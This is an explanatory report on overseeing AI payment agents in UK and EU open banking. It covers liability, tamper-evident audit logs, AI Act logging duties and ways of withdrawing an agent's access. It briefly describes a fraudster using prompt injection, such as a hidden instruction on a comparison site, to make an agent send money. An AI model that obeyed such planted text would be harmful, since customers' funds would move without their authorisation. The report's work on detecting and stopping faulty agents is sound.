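If a customer did not authorise a payment, British law normally requires the bank to refund them by the end of the next business day. When a third-party provider started the payment, the bank still refunds the customer first, then claims the money back if the provider was at fault.

If a fraudster tricked the customer into approving a bank transfer, a separate reimbursement rule applies. The sending firm must repay the customer in most cases, up to £85,000, and the receiving firm bears half the cost. Customers made 126,000 claims between October 2024, when the rule took effect, and June 2025, according to the *Joint response from the Financial Conduct Authority and the Payment Systems Regulator*. That was about 15% fewer than in the same months a year earlier.

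A misled agent fits neither rule well. Suppose the savings customer lets an agent pay up to £100 at a time to any savings provider it chooses. A fraudster posing as a savings bank then uses prompt injection to get the agent to send £95. The customer can say they never authorised that payment, but the customer's bank can reply that they approved the limits and the payment met them. As the AI lawyer Malcolm Dowden explains in Pinsent Masons' *‘High’ priority to establish agentic payment protocols, says UK Treasury* (2026), nobody can say who is liable until they have worked out whether the agent exceeded its authority.

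The rule for tricked customers also fits awkwardly, because the fraudster deceived only the software, not the customer. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the defence and security think tank RUSI, says regulation has yet to catch up with this shift from deceiving customers to deceiving software. The rule covers only bank transfers, so it would not apply at all if the agent had paid by card. The failed rent payment fits both rules even less well, because it involved no fraud, only a bad decision within the limits.

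Pinsent Masons' *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like* suggests that a court or ombudsman should ask what the customer allowed the agent to do, and then whether each payment was within those limits. The company that deployed the agent might take some responsibility for checking this. The test would work well for a payment like April's £40, had the bank let it through by mistake, but it would not settle the £95 payment, which was within the limits. For such cases, the law firm expects regulators to extend the reimbursement rule to manipulated agents. Regulators would then have to decide whether the software's developer should pay when its product was insecure.

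Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has raised a more basic difficulty. A person who appoints a human agent is usually responsible for what the agent does within the instructions, and the agent is responsible for anything beyond them. An AI agent has no legal personality, so it cannot be liable. The law could treat it as a tool and make its user responsible for everything it does. That would end the arguments about authority, but ordinary customers would bear losses they could neither foresee nor prevent.

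### Why banks ask for a human

Until the law is clearer, a bank that accepts an agent's payment takes on a risk it cannot easily price. It may have to refund the customer and then pursue an agent company that disputes the claim or has no money. Asking the customer to approve the payment costs little by comparison and leaves a record that they accepted the amount and payee. The bank might still have to pay part of a later fraud claim, but it would not have to argue about what the customer meant in January. Mills therefore expects banks to insist on approval at each step.

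Banks can also delay some payments for up to 72 hours when they have reasonable grounds to suspect this kind of fraud and need time to contact the customer. Agents may often trigger such suspicions. Freshfields points out that fraud systems commonly treat a burst of payment requests as a sign that someone has taken over an account, and that an agent can produce the same pattern legitimately.

Freshfields advises financial firms to share the risk with agent developers by contract. In Britain this conflicts with open banking law, which bars banks from requiring a licensed provider to sign a contract before it gets access. The ban stops banks from using contract terms to keep out competitors, but it also stops them from insisting on a promise to cover an agent's mistakes. The government is asking whether to relax the ban in some circumstances, mainly so that banks can charge heavy users. A regulator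 that allowed contracts about liability would need to stop banks from using them to shut agents out.

### What each side wants

Banks want better evidence of what the customer agreed to. At a November 2026 conference held by The Clearing House, a US payments company owned by large banks, panellists discussed how a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). AP2 would only partly solve this because, to protect privacy, it sends the list of items to the shop and the payment limits to the payment firms. The two can be matched in a dispute, but the bank would not normally see both before paying.

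PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on 7 December that regulators were examining whether banks' liability policies for AI agents were unfair.

Agent companies have concentrated on producing the evidence. AP2's documentation says the protocol should help payment networks decide who is accountable, but it does not commit Google or any other agent operator to paying for mistakes. The companies with the most to gain or lose from a dispute are also helping to decide what will count as proof. Google has contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards. Members from Google and OpenAI help chair its group on how users delegate actions to agents, and members from Mastercard and Visa chair its group on payments.

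In research for Mills, about 26% of people said they trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, but few realised that the usual formal routes to compensation would not apply. A signed authorisation could even weaken a customer's claim if a bank used it as proof that the customer had agreed to whatever the agent did. Pinsent Masons expects new consumer protections, such as rights to pause, reverse or cap an agent's activity and to contest its purchases.

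The British government has not yet chosen between these interests. The Treasury calls a trust framework for agent payments a "high" priority and wants industry to lead on standards, though it is open to legislating. It is consulting on whether the rules on consent, authentication and unauthorised payments need to change. The FCA is planning a framework that covers delegated authority and accountability, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). Meanwhile, in its November 2026 guidance, the FCA tells firms whose agents move money to work out which of their activities need authorisation (Albu, 2026, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*).

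Regulators could require every bank to accept signed authorisations in a common format. But banks may still add their own approval pages unless the law also specifies who bears the loss when a payment passes every check and turns out to be wrong.

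## Keeping records that an overseer can use

Before anyone can decide who pays for a bad transfer, they have to establish what happened. If the savings customer complains in April that an agent put their money in the wrong account, three kinds of record could help, and a different party holds each one.

The bank's request log shows that a company with a valid certificate asked for a payment at a certain time, and whether the bank made it. It contains nothing about the agent's reasons.

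The agent operator can keep a log of the agent's work, including the customer's instruction, the pages the agent read, the tools it called and any reasoning it wrote down. Of the three, only this log could reveal that a comparison website contained a hidden instruction. But the operator that holds the log may be the one at fault, and the reasoning a model writes down is not always a true account of what led to its choice.

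The regulator receives summary data from many firms, such as the number of failed requests or complaints. It can use these figures to compare firms or notice a sudden problem, but not to find out why a particular customer's money moved.

### What open banking supervisors receive

In *Open Finance Oversight and Supervision*, Dias, Mazer and Jeník (2026) describe what supervisors collect in practice. They wrote it for CGAP, a financial inclusion group at the World Bank, and drew on the experience of authorities and industry bodies in ten countries. The study covers open finance, which extends open banking to products such as investments, insurance and pensions.

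| Subject | Typical figures | Whose conduct they mostly reflect |
|---|---|---|
| API performance | Uptime, response time, share of calls that succeed or fail | Banks |
| Growth | Participating firms, API calls, active consents, linked accounts | The whole market |
| Disputes and incidents | Disputes between firms, time taken to resolve them, outages, fraud | Both sides |
| Complaints | Number and type of customer complaints | Both sides |
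| Use of customer data | What firms collect, why, and whom they pass it to | Third-party providers |

Most of the routine figures measure whether banks are providing the access they owe. If a bank's API fails, its uptime falls and the supervisor can act. But these figures don't reveal when a budgeting firm misuses its customers' transactions, because its API calls still succeed. Supervisors mostly rely on questionnaires and special reviews to learn how firms use data. Brazil's central bank has added a complaint category for data used beyond the agreed purpose, but customers have to notice the misuse to report it.

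This emphasis made sense when the main worry was that banks would obstruct competitors. An overseer of AI agents would need to know much more about the caller.

Countries also differ in how they collect data and how often. British firms report individually and fairly infrequently, and the FCA collects fraud figures twice a year. Australian firms file reports twice a year, and their systems also send performance figures to the competition authority daily. In Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, API calls pass through a central hub, which produces the logs.

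Brazil has the most detailed system in the study. Its firms connect to one another directly, and both sides of each call report it to Open Finance Brasil, an industry-run body. The body checks that the two reports agree and removes the duplicate. In January 2026 it handled data on 10 billion calls a week. It uses this and other information to score each firm from 1 to 10, and the central bank has remote access to the dashboards and the underlying data. Until mid-2024 the body collected spreadsheets and could run only basic checks.

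Monitoring on this scale is labor-intensive. Open Finance Brasil has just over 100 employees, and half of them work on it. The FCA has a dedicated open banking team, but Dias and colleagues found no team there that systematically oversees the whole ecosystem. Colombia, Mexico, Indonesia and the Philippines leave the work to staff who supervise payments or technology risk. None of the authorities studied runs its own advanced monitoring software for open finance.

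Firms that only read accounts tend to receive the least individual supervision because authorities regard them as simple. A savings agent that recommends an account but leaves the customer to move the money could fall into this group, even though its advice might affect thousands of people.

The study recommends designing the reporting system before launch, since missing data is hard to add later. It describes monthly or quarterly figures as too slow for spotting operational problems, and warns that large banks may struggle more than small firms to supply the data because they hold so much of it in separate old systems. These conclusions come from interviews and desk research, and the study does not test whether richer data led supervisors to catch more misconduct.

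### Rebuilding one transfer

Suppose the savings customer's new account is already open, and at 02:14 on 3 March the agent moves £10,000 from bank A to bank B. In April the customer finds out that bank B's attractive rate lasted only a month. An investigator wants to know whether the agent missed the small print, ignored it or never had access to it.

In a well-designed system, the parties would log roughly the following:

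| Party | Fields in its log |
|---|---|
| Agent operator | Customer's instruction, authorisation identifier, agent identifier, model version, pages read, accounts compared, time of request, bank A's order number |
| Bank A | Operator's certificate, agent identifier, authorisation identifier, amount, destination account, results of its checks, order number, time of payment |
| Bank B | Sender's name and account, amount, payment reference, time of arrival |

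Bank B never dealt with the agent, so its record shows an ordinary transfer. The investigator uses the payment reference, amount and time to find the matching payment at bank A. Bank A's entry identifies the operator, the agent and the authorisation. The operator can then retrieve the log for that agent and authorisation, which shows that the agent read a table of headline rates and never opened bank B's terms.

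Each missing field would break this chain in a different way:

- **No agent identifier.** The investigator can still find the company, but not which of its agents sent the request. If one faulty version made 400 bad transfers and a sound version made 9,000 good ones, bank A's log would mix them together.
- **No authorisation identifier.** The investigator knows which agent acted but not under which permission. The customer might have approved transfers of up to £1,000 in January and up to £20,000 in February, then cancelled the larger permission. Whether the agent exceeded its authority depends on which one it used.
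- **No reliable time.** Suppose the operator's log shows that the customer cancelled the permission at 09:00:00, and bank A's log shows a payment at 09:00:20. The payment looks unauthorised. But if bank A's clock was 30 seconds fast, the payment really went out at 08:59:50, ten seconds before the cancellation.

The parties must also write these fields in the same format. Brazil can compare two reports of the same call only because its rules standardise details such as labels and timestamps. An investigator could work out that "savings-agent-7" in one log is "SA007" in another, but nobody could do that by hand for millions of payments. Brazil's matching covers only the two ends of one API call, but an investigator following the £10,000 has to connect an instruction, an API call and a bank transfer.

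### What agent protocols record

Agent protocols do not yet guarantee such a trail. Mills says that MCP lacks strong audit standards because its designers intended it for general use, not regulated finance. Racioppi adds that MCP leaves most rules about an agent's authority to whoever builds the system. Developers then keep whatever their software logs, usually in unsigned files that someone with access can edit. Two banks could both offer MCP servers and keep records that an investigator cannot match to each other.

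AP2's signed authorisations and error receipts are better evidence of a purchase, but they do not record the search before it. They could prove that an agent bought a £95 pair of shoes within a £100 limit, but not that it passed over the same pair for £80.

Mandato, the proxy that checks an agent's tool calls, would also record each decision, along with the time, the request, the exact version of the authorisation and the result of each condition. For April's refused £40 payment, the record would show that the only condition not met was the monthly limit.

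To expose later changes, the design links the records in a chain. It uses a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The fingerprint of each record also depends on the one before it:

h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ r₃)

Here r₃ is the third record, h₂ is the second record's fingerprint, H is the hash function and ‖ joins the two pieces of data.

A toy version shows the effect. Multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the new payment and keep the last two digits, starting from zero. Now suppose someone later changes the second payment from £100 to £80:

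| Payment | Original amount | Original fingerprint | Altered amount | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £90 | 90 | £90 | 90 |
| 2 | £100 | 30 | £80 | 10 |
| 3 | £95 | 05 | £95 | 65 |

The third payment is the same in both versions, but its fingerprint has changed from 05 to 65. Anyone who kept the original final fingerprint can tell that something earlier is different. Real hash functions produce far longer fingerprints, so nobody can feasibly find an alteration that leaves the final one unchanged.

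An operator that controls the whole log could still alter a record and recalculate everything after it in the chain. Racioppi therefore has the system regularly combine a batch of records into one fingerprint and send it to an outside company for a dated stamp. Under EU law, data stamped by an approved company is presumed intact. The operator can still change or drop records before they are stamped. Stamping more often or having a second party sign the records reduces this risk, but both cost more.

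A chained log can also contain false information. If the operator's software recorded the wrong web page in March, the chain will preserve the mistake. An auditor can call the log complete only if every request had to pass through the program that writes it. Mandato meets this condition for the tools behind its proxy, but an agent might have tools outside it.

### The EU's logging rules

The EU's AI Act requires logging only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use.

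The article lists minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system checked, what input produced a match and who verified the result. Because other high-risk systems have no such list, two banks could satisfy the article with logs that share no identifier.

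According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a company that supplies a high-risk system under its own name must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Financial institutions keep theirs with the other documents that financial law requires. *Record-Keeping*, a draft compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP, gives the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. Six months is short for financial complaints, because a customer who notices a poor decision only when the annual interest arrives could find that the log has been deleted.

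None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, but an amendment signed in July 2026 and published on EUR-Lex moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety laws cover, such as lifts and toys, the date is now 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Agent operators that switch models several times a year will want to know whether a new model counts as a significant change.

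Many everyday agents will fall outside the rules. Classification depends on what a system is for, and draft guidelines from the European Commission start from the list of uses in Annex III, which covers fields such as employment, education and law enforcement. In finance, the list includes judging people's creditworthiness, according to DLA Piper (2026), and Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) gives insurance pricing as another example. An agent that assesses loan applicants for a bank would normally be high-risk, but the list does not include moving savings or buying shoes.

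Even a listed use can be exempt if the system poses no significant risk, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. The Act also does not treat people who use AI for personal purposes as "deployers", the organisations that have duties when they use a system, so someone running an agent at home has no duty under the Act to keep its logs. Because the Act is EU law, it would also not help the British savings customer with a purely domestic complaint.

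Better coverage would not solve every problem with the logs. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs and tool calls miss many failures in work that people and AI share. People may misunderstand who is responsible for a task, or approve something without properly checking it. A log might show that the savings customer tapped "approve" at 08:31, but not that the screen hid bank B's terms behind a link.

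### Central collection or local logs

An overseer can collect records in one place or leave them with firms and request them when something goes wrong. The best argument for central collection is that some problems, such as a faulty update to a model that several operators share, are hard for any one firm to see. If the records stay with the firms, an investigator may never learn of such a problem and so never request them.

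Mills bases his case for near real-time supervision on problems like this. At present, firms assemble evidence and submit returns, and supervisors read them and ask questions, often after the harm has happened. He wants the FCA to receive more continuous data on outcomes and use AI to look for unusual patterns across firms. The FCA's own agents could test firms' evidence and draft requests for information, but human supervisors would decide whether to intervene. Mills also expects continuous reporting to spare firms some one-off data requests.

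He acknowledges that firms would have to supply more structured data, which may not fit their existing reporting systems, and that small firms would need simpler methods or more time. Closer monitoring could also discourage innovation and reasonable risk-taking unless the FCA decides which deviations are serious enough to matter. He recommends first studying whether it is feasible to collect the data the system needs, then introducing the system in phases. Dias and colleagues found no systematic open banking oversight at the FCA, so the regulator would have little existing oversight to build on.

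Brazil's ten billion calls a week, or about 16,500 every second, give a sense of how much data might be involved. The central system there collects details about the calls but not the account data inside them. Full agent logs would be much larger, because one search for a savings account could involve dozens of web pages.

They would also contain far more private information. A customer might tell an agent that they want a separate account because they are planning to leave their partner. Neither the bank nor a regulator looking for faulty rate comparisons needs to know that. Collecting such conversations centrally would also attract thieves. Dias and colleagues warn that detailed, frequent data strains an authority's security and storage, and that even a leak from a directory of participating firms could expose the authority to legal claims.

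Local storage limits how much one breach can reveal, though a small operator may protect its logs badly. It also relies on the operator to keep the logs and hand them over. The amended AI Act gives the EU's AI Office strong powers to demand both from companies that supply an AI system and the general-purpose model behind it. The office can order these companies to retain data, and it can enter their premises and copy their records. If a company resists, the office can impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. These powers do not cover AI systems from financial institutions that financial authorities supervise. Because the office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act, it could not open an operator's log just to settle the savings customer's complaint.

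The two approaches work better together. A central body could receive the agent identifier, authorisation identifier, time and outcome of each transaction, along with a fingerprint of the full record. The operator would keep the instruction and the reasoning. If the central data showed a cluster of bad transfers, an investigator could request those records and check them against the fingerprints. Mandato's design similarly replaces sensitive values in the log with fingerprints, so that the operator can later prove what the values were. The system would have to mix a secret random number into each fingerprint, because otherwise anyone could guess a value such as £95 and check whether its fingerprint matched. Even the smaller central record could reveal a pattern of behaviour, so it would need strict rules on access and deletion.

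Brazil already divides the work in a similar way, and its experience shows that the choice of central body matters. The firms that Open Finance Brasil monitors also fund it, with large banks covering about 40% of its budget. The central bank cannot penalise Open Finance Brasil directly and can only act against its members. A British equivalent for agents would have a further gap, because it would need operators to send their half of each record, and many general-purpose AI companies are outside the FCA's regulation.

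## Withdrawing an agent's access

If records show that an agent is moving customers' money wrongly, someone has to stop it. In British open banking, an agent's access can be withdrawn at six levels. The higher the level, the more people lose a service when the agent loses access.

| What ends | Who can end it | Ground | How fast | Who else loses access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One customer's consent | The customer | None needed | Once the bank or provider processes the request | Nobody |
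| One access token | The bank that issued it | The customer's withdrawal, or unauthorised or fraudulent access | At the next call, if the bank checks | Nobody, if the token covers one customer |
| The company's registration with a bank | That bank | Unauthorised or fraudulent access by the company | Once the bank updates its systems | The company's other customers at that bank |
| The company's certificate | The issuer | Loss of authorisation, or a stolen key | When each bank next checks the certificate's status | Its customers at every bank, until it has a replacement |
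| The company's directory entry | Open Banking Limited | The directory's rules, including loss of authorisation | When each bank refreshes its copy | Its customers at every bank that relies on the directory |
| The company's licence | The FCA | Failure to meet the conditions of authorisation, or risk to customers | At once in law, later in banks' systems | All customers of the licensed service |

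A customer can withdraw consent without giving a reason, but under *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* a bank may deny a provider access to an account only for "reasonably justified and duly evidenced reasons" relating to unauthorised or fraudulent access by that provider. The bank must tell the customer why, beforehand if possible, report the incident to the FCA immediately, and restore access once the reasons no longer justify the block. The FCA's *SUP 15.14 Notifications under the Payment Services Regulations* requires only one report when a bank blocks one provider from thousands of accounts on the same facts.

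These grounds suit cases of theft better than cases where an agent malfunctions. If an agent makes foolish payments within the limits the customer approved, its access is arguably neither unauthorised nor fraudulent, so the bank may have no right to block it. Banks can have wider powers over payment instruments such as cards. A bank's contract with its customer may let it stop a card on reasonable grounds relating to the card's security, or because it suspects fraud. A rule for agents could similarly let banks pause an agent that was plainly malfunctioning, while keeping the duty to report.

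The FCA can act against a whole company without waiting for a bank. *First Supervisory Notice Currency Matters Limited* (2025) barred a payments firm from taking on new customers, or accepting more money from existing ones, without the FCA's written consent. The restrictions took effect the same day. *First Supervisory Notice Paywiser Limited* (2026) also imposed immediate restrictions, because the FCA said the firm could not manage its affairs soundly and was putting customers at risk. Neither was an open banking case. If the FCA barred an open banking provider from taking new customers, the provider's certificate would still be valid, so the restriction would depend largely on the provider obeying it.

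When a company loses its licence altogether, banks' computers can detect this through its certificate and its directory entry. The FCA's *Amendments to the open banking identification requirements (eIDAS certificates)* requires issuers of the alternative certificates that Britain introduced after Brexit to revoke a company's certificate as soon as it is no longer authorised. Open Banking Limited's directory also shows banks whether a company and its software are active.

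Revoking access at too low a level can let an agent regain it. If a bank revokes a token but keeps the company's registration, the company may be able to get another token. South therefore distinguishes revoking an agent's access from removing its identity and everything attached to it, and warns that a compromised agent that keeps its registration remains a dormant threat.

### Why withdrawal takes time

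A bank can refuse a token it issued the next time an agent tries to use it. Delays arise mostly when someone other than the bank decides whether to withdraw access, or when the agent has passed its authority on.

Otsuka and colleagues point out that a token may work long after the reasons for issuing it have gone, because the services that accept it typically have no direct channel back to the organisation that issued it. Banks may also cache the directory or a certificate's status, keeping a local copy to avoid requesting it every time. Open Banking Limited has asked banks whether they cache its directory. If a bank refreshed its copy every hour, on the hour, a company that became inactive at 10:01 could keep its access until 11:00.

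Delegated authority can last even longer. Some token formats let an agent make a more restricted copy of its token for a second agent without contacting the issuer. Suppose the savings agent gives such a copy to a specialist transfer agent, and the customer then cancels the savings agent. The copy still has a valid signature, and South finds no clear, immediate way to pass the cancellation down the chain. Zou and colleagues list the lack of "cascading revocation", which would cancel a permission and everything derived from it, among the causes of delegation abuse. Making each agent request its token from a central server instead would simplify revocation but slow every handover.

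Short-lived tokens limit the delay without any extra checks. If a token lasts ten minutes and the issuer refuses to renew it, the agent loses access within ten minutes, and after five on average. However, the issuer has to replace the token six times an hour for every active agent.

The bank can run a status check on every call, asking the issuer or directory whether the permission still stands before acting on the request. This removes the wait but slows every request and makes the whole system depend on the status service. If that service fails, the bank must either refuse every agent or let them all through unchecked.

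The OpenID Foundation's Continuous Access Evaluation Protocol takes a third approach: the issuer sends a signal to subscribed services as soon as it withdraws access. Services don't have to check with the issuer before handling each request, but a service that missed the signal or never subscribed will keep accepting the agent's token.

### What a runaway agent costs

Suppose a faulty agent starts making six £50 payments a minute from a well-funded account. The bank takes 15 minutes to notice and 30 to decide what to do, and the withdrawal of the agent's access takes another 10 to reach every system that needs it.

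| Stage | Minutes | Payments | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 15 | 90 | £4,500 |
| Decision | 30 | 180 | £9,000 |
| Propagation | 10 | 60 | £3,000 |
| Total | 55 | 330 | £16,500 |

Checking the permission's status on every call would remove the last ten minutes and reduce the loss to £13,500. Halving the decision time would save more (£4,500) because over half the money is lost while people are deciding.

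A £300 monthly limit reduces the loss far more than either. The agent reaches it after one minute, and the bank refuses the seventh payment even if nobody has noticed the fault. For cases where revocation may be late, South recommends issuing credentials that allow only a fixed number of operations. A credential valid for ten payments would cap this loss at £500.

Limits cannot replace revocation, however. A £300 monthly limit resets, so an agent that went wrong at 23:59 on 31 March could take £600 from a customer by 00:01. The limit also applies to each customer separately, so a fault that reached 10,000 customers could cost them £3 million in total, even at £300 each. Revocation would protect the customers the fault had not yet reached.

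A low limit would also make the savings agent useless, since its job is to move £10,000. If it sends that sum to the wrong account in a single payment, even immediate revocation comes too late. For large transfers, the bank needs a control that works before the money leaves, such as a list of permitted payees, a delay or the customer's approval. For rapid small payments, the bank could have software pause the agent at the first sign of trouble, then have a person decide whether to withdraw its access. A mistaken pause would inconvenience customers, but that is easier to put right than an empty account.

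### When regulators have acted

There is little public information about suspended open banking providers, especially about what happened to their customers. In response to an information request, the FCA's *Information on authorisation of open banking third-party providers* (2025) supplied a list of every provider ever authorised in the UK, including those that later lost their authorisation, but the list doesn't show how customers were affected.

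Australia's data-sharing scheme, the Consumer Data Right, has a public page for suspended data recipients, *Current suspensions*, which lists none. The ACCC, the competition regulator that accredits these companies, can also take the milder step of adding conditions to an accreditation. Its *Conditions on accreditation* records that it did this to Solar Analytics in May 2026 and to Basiq in June.

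The clearest case is Kevin, a Lithuanian open banking payments firm that had raised $65 million in 2022. In 2024 the Bank of Lithuania barred it from serving new customers until it met its capital requirements, and appointed an outside supervisor who had to approve all its decisions. According to Finextra's *Bank of Lithuania puts halt on new customers for local paytech Kevin*, the firm was almost four months late with its audited accounts and lacked adequate internal controls. The order let Kevin keep serving existing customers for the time being. Kevin went bankrupt in September, and the central bank then revoked its licence, according to Fintech Baltic's *Fintech in Lithuania in 2024*. Little has been published about how the shops that used Kevin coped. The case concerned the firm's finances and controls, not misuse of its access to bank accounts.

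After Lithuania's central bank revoked the licence of PayrNet, an electronic money firm that held customers' money, customers had to apply to the insolvent firm itself for repayment, according to the Austrian regulator FMA's *Revocation of Licence of UAB PAYRNET*. PayrNet also issued gift cards for many Irish shopping centres, according to Business Post's *Lithuanian regulators revoke licence of payments firm Payrnet*, so its failure could affect shoppers who had never heard of it. An agent operator that only starts payments would not hold customers' money, but its failure could still interrupt services that depended on it.

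Brexit, not misconduct, prompted the largest planned withdrawal. The EBA announced that British providers' eIDAS certificates would end with the Brexit transition on 31 December 2020. This would have stopped the providers from serving customers, according to Retail Banker International. The alternative certificates prevented that. The providers knew the date in advance, whereas a regulator dealing with a faulty agent might have only minutes to act.

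### Removing one model version

Open banking has a way to remove a company or one of its apps, but not an AI model. Suppose a model update causes savings agents to misread account numbers, and 2,000 operators have adopted it. If each is registered with the nine largest banks, the banks would have to block 18,000 registrations, which would also cut off those operators' services that use other models.

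Australia offers a partial precedent because its register lists software products separately. The ACCC can deactivate one product, which triggers the deletion or de-identification of the data the product collected. But each product is an app, and hundreds of apps may use the same model, so deactivating one would not end the model's access through the others.

If agents had to declare their model version, and did so accurately, banks could refuse every request from agents running a faulty version. Operators that had kept the previous version ready could switch back and continue serving customers.

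The model's supplier could instead withdraw the version. That would cut off every operator that rents it, including those using it for harmless work outside finance, but operators that had downloaded copies to their own machines could keep running them. The FCA might also lack the power to order a withdrawal. Mills suggests that the FCA consider asking for wider powers over "critical third parties", suppliers on which many financial firms depend. Its present powers over these suppliers cover only systemic issues.

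He also recommends a joint plan for AI incidents that affect many firms. The plan would set out agreed roles and criteria for escalating a problem, and the authorities would rehearse it. In the runaway example, the decision took 30 minutes with only one bank involved. Several regulators and a foreign AI company would presumably need much longer unless they had settled in advance who could act.

### When withdrawal stops at one platform

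When a customer switches off an agent in their bank's app, the agent might still hold a card credential and have access to several shops, though the customer may believe they have stopped it everywhere. Mills describes revocation across today's competing systems as "platform-specific and inconsistent".

South points to two standards that could help extend a withdrawal to other services. The Shared Signals Framework lets organisations notify one another of security events, and OpenID Provider Commands lets an identity provider instruct another service to end a user's access. Both work only if the services support them and the sender knows where the agent has been accepted. A regulatory mandate could require banks and large platforms to act on these notifications and commands.

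A shared signal would also spread mistakes. If one bank wrongly reported an agent as compromised, every shop and bank that acted on the report would cut it off. To reduce this risk, they could pause the agent for an hour after one bank's report and require confirmation from the issuer or a regulator before cutting it off permanently.

### Stopping an agent halfway through a task

Respondents to Mills's review described agents that switch customers' energy, insurance or mortgage providers. Suppose an agent cancels a customer's home insurance and loses access before buying the new policy. The withdrawal leaves the customer uninsured, and they may not find out until they need to claim.

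Withdrawing a popular agent's access could cause enormous disruption. Mills notes that Alipay's system for agent payments handled 120 million transactions in one week in February 2026, or about 700,000 an hour. Even a short suspension of a system that size would leave many people with unpaid bills or half-finished purchases.

In Australia, the ACCC warns banks that breaking consents outside the circumstances its rules allow can disadvantage consumers who rely on the services involved. In the country's separate digital identity system, a company can ask to suspend one service or all of them, for a fixed time or indefinitely. The regulator considers the effect on the wider system before approving a request, according to the Digital ID Regulator's *Suspend Accreditation and/or Approval Application form* (2024).

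An agent regime could likewise withdraw access in stages. The operator would stop accepting new tasks immediately, while the agent finished the ones it had started, within tight limits. This would suit an operator that was running out of money or had let its paperwork lapse. But an agent under an attacker's control should lose all access at once, and the operator could then use its logs to send each customer a list of unfinished tasks.

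### Notice and appeal

When a British bank blocks a provider, the rule on denying access requires it to notify the customer and the FCA, but not the provider. The bank does not have to tell the customer if doing so would compromise security. The FCA must assess the case and take whatever measures it considers appropriate, so a provider has some protection against a bank that wants to exclude a competitor. However, the rule sets no deadline for the assessment, and a small agent company might lose its customers while it waits.

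Court appeals can be much slower. The Bank of Lithuania revoked the licence of the payments firm ABC Projektai in April 2020, according to Chambers' *CJEU deliberates on the distinction between the issuance of e-money and payment*. The firm won a partial victory in June 2024, more than four years later. The Supreme Administrative Court of Lithuania upheld the findings on money-laundering controls but rejected one that the firm had issued electronic money without permission, according to the court's *SACL reverses an impact measure following an interpretation by the CJEU* (2024). It found revocation too severe and replaced it with a suspension that ended less than two weeks after the ruling.

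Requiring a full hearing before any action would be no better, given how much an agent can spend in 55 minutes. A regulator could instead impose a short suspension at once, tell the operator why, and let it lapse unless someone independent confirmed it within, say, two days. Lithuania's central bank has used an order with an end date. The FMA's *Warning by Bank of Lithuania regarding UAB Lux International Payment System* reports that the bank told the electronic money firm to stop serving all customers during an investigation, until 31 January 2027 at the latest, but did not suspend its licence. Even with an end date, a stoppage that long might put an agent operator out of business.

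Deciding who can appeal is harder when a model version is removed. The supplier has the technical evidence but may hold no financial licence, while thousands of operators could lose business over a fault they did not cause. A single fast review open to the supplier and the operators would avoid thousands of separate appeals. An operator could also ask for an exemption if it could show that its own safeguards caught the fault.

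## Agents that log in as the customer

An API lets a bank identify, limit and cut off only the programs that use it. An agent that can operate a web browser doesn't need the API. It can sign in with the customer's password, or take over once the customer has signed in. It presents no certificate or signed authorisation and has no access token of its own. If the bank ends the session, it also shuts out the customer. Regulators could therefore enforce an API mandate perfectly and still miss much of what agents do.

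### Screen scraping before AI

Financial firms started copying data from online banking pages in the late 1990s, when banks offered no APIs. The American company Yodlee used customers' passwords to show their accounts at several banks on one page. Budgeting apps later used the same method to sort customers' spending, and lenders used it to check applicants' income. In Germany, the payment service Sofort asked online shoppers for their bank login and used it to start a transfer to the shop, which could then send the goods before the money arrived.

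These firms liked scraping because they needed nobody's permission. It worked at any bank with a website and gave them everything the customer could see. But their software broke whenever a bank redesigned a page, and customers had to trust a company with a password that opened the whole account. To cut off one company, a customer had to change the password, which cut off all the others too.

Banks objected on security grounds to services that logged in as the customer, but competition authorities did not always accept this argument. German banks' terms barred customers from entering their login codes on services such as Sofort. In 2016 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, rejected the banks' security justification and found that these terms unlawfully restricted competition.

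The EU's second Payment Services Directive, known as PSD2, gave such firms a right of access from 2018 but made them get a licence. The technical details caused a long argument. The European Banking Authority wanted to end unidentified scraping and did not want to make banks keep a second route open beside their APIs. Financial technology firms replied that a bank could then cripple them by running a bad API. The European Commission sided largely with the firms, and the rules that applied from September 2019 were a compromise:

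- A bank could offer an API or let providers use the customer's own login pages, as long as the providers identified themselves.
- A bank that chose an API also had to keep the login pages available to providers as a fallback. The rules presume that an API has failed if five requests in a row get no answer within 30 seconds.
- A provider using the fallback still had to identify itself, take only the data its service needed and log what it accessed. Its regulator could ask for the logs and for an explanation.
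- A national regulator could exempt a bank from the fallback if providers had used its API widely for at least three months, the API met performance standards and the bank fixed problems promptly.

The exemption gave banks a reason to build decent APIs, and the fallback protected providers in the meantime. The most useful part for AI agents is probably the provider's duty to identify itself. A provider could use pages made for people and still tell the bank who it was, so oversight did not have to depend on whether it used those pages or the API.

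PSD2 covers only payment accounts. Many savings accounts, mortgages and pensions fall outside it, and firms kept scraping those. In 2023 the Commission proposed dropping the permanent fallback and relying on APIs with stricter performance requirements.

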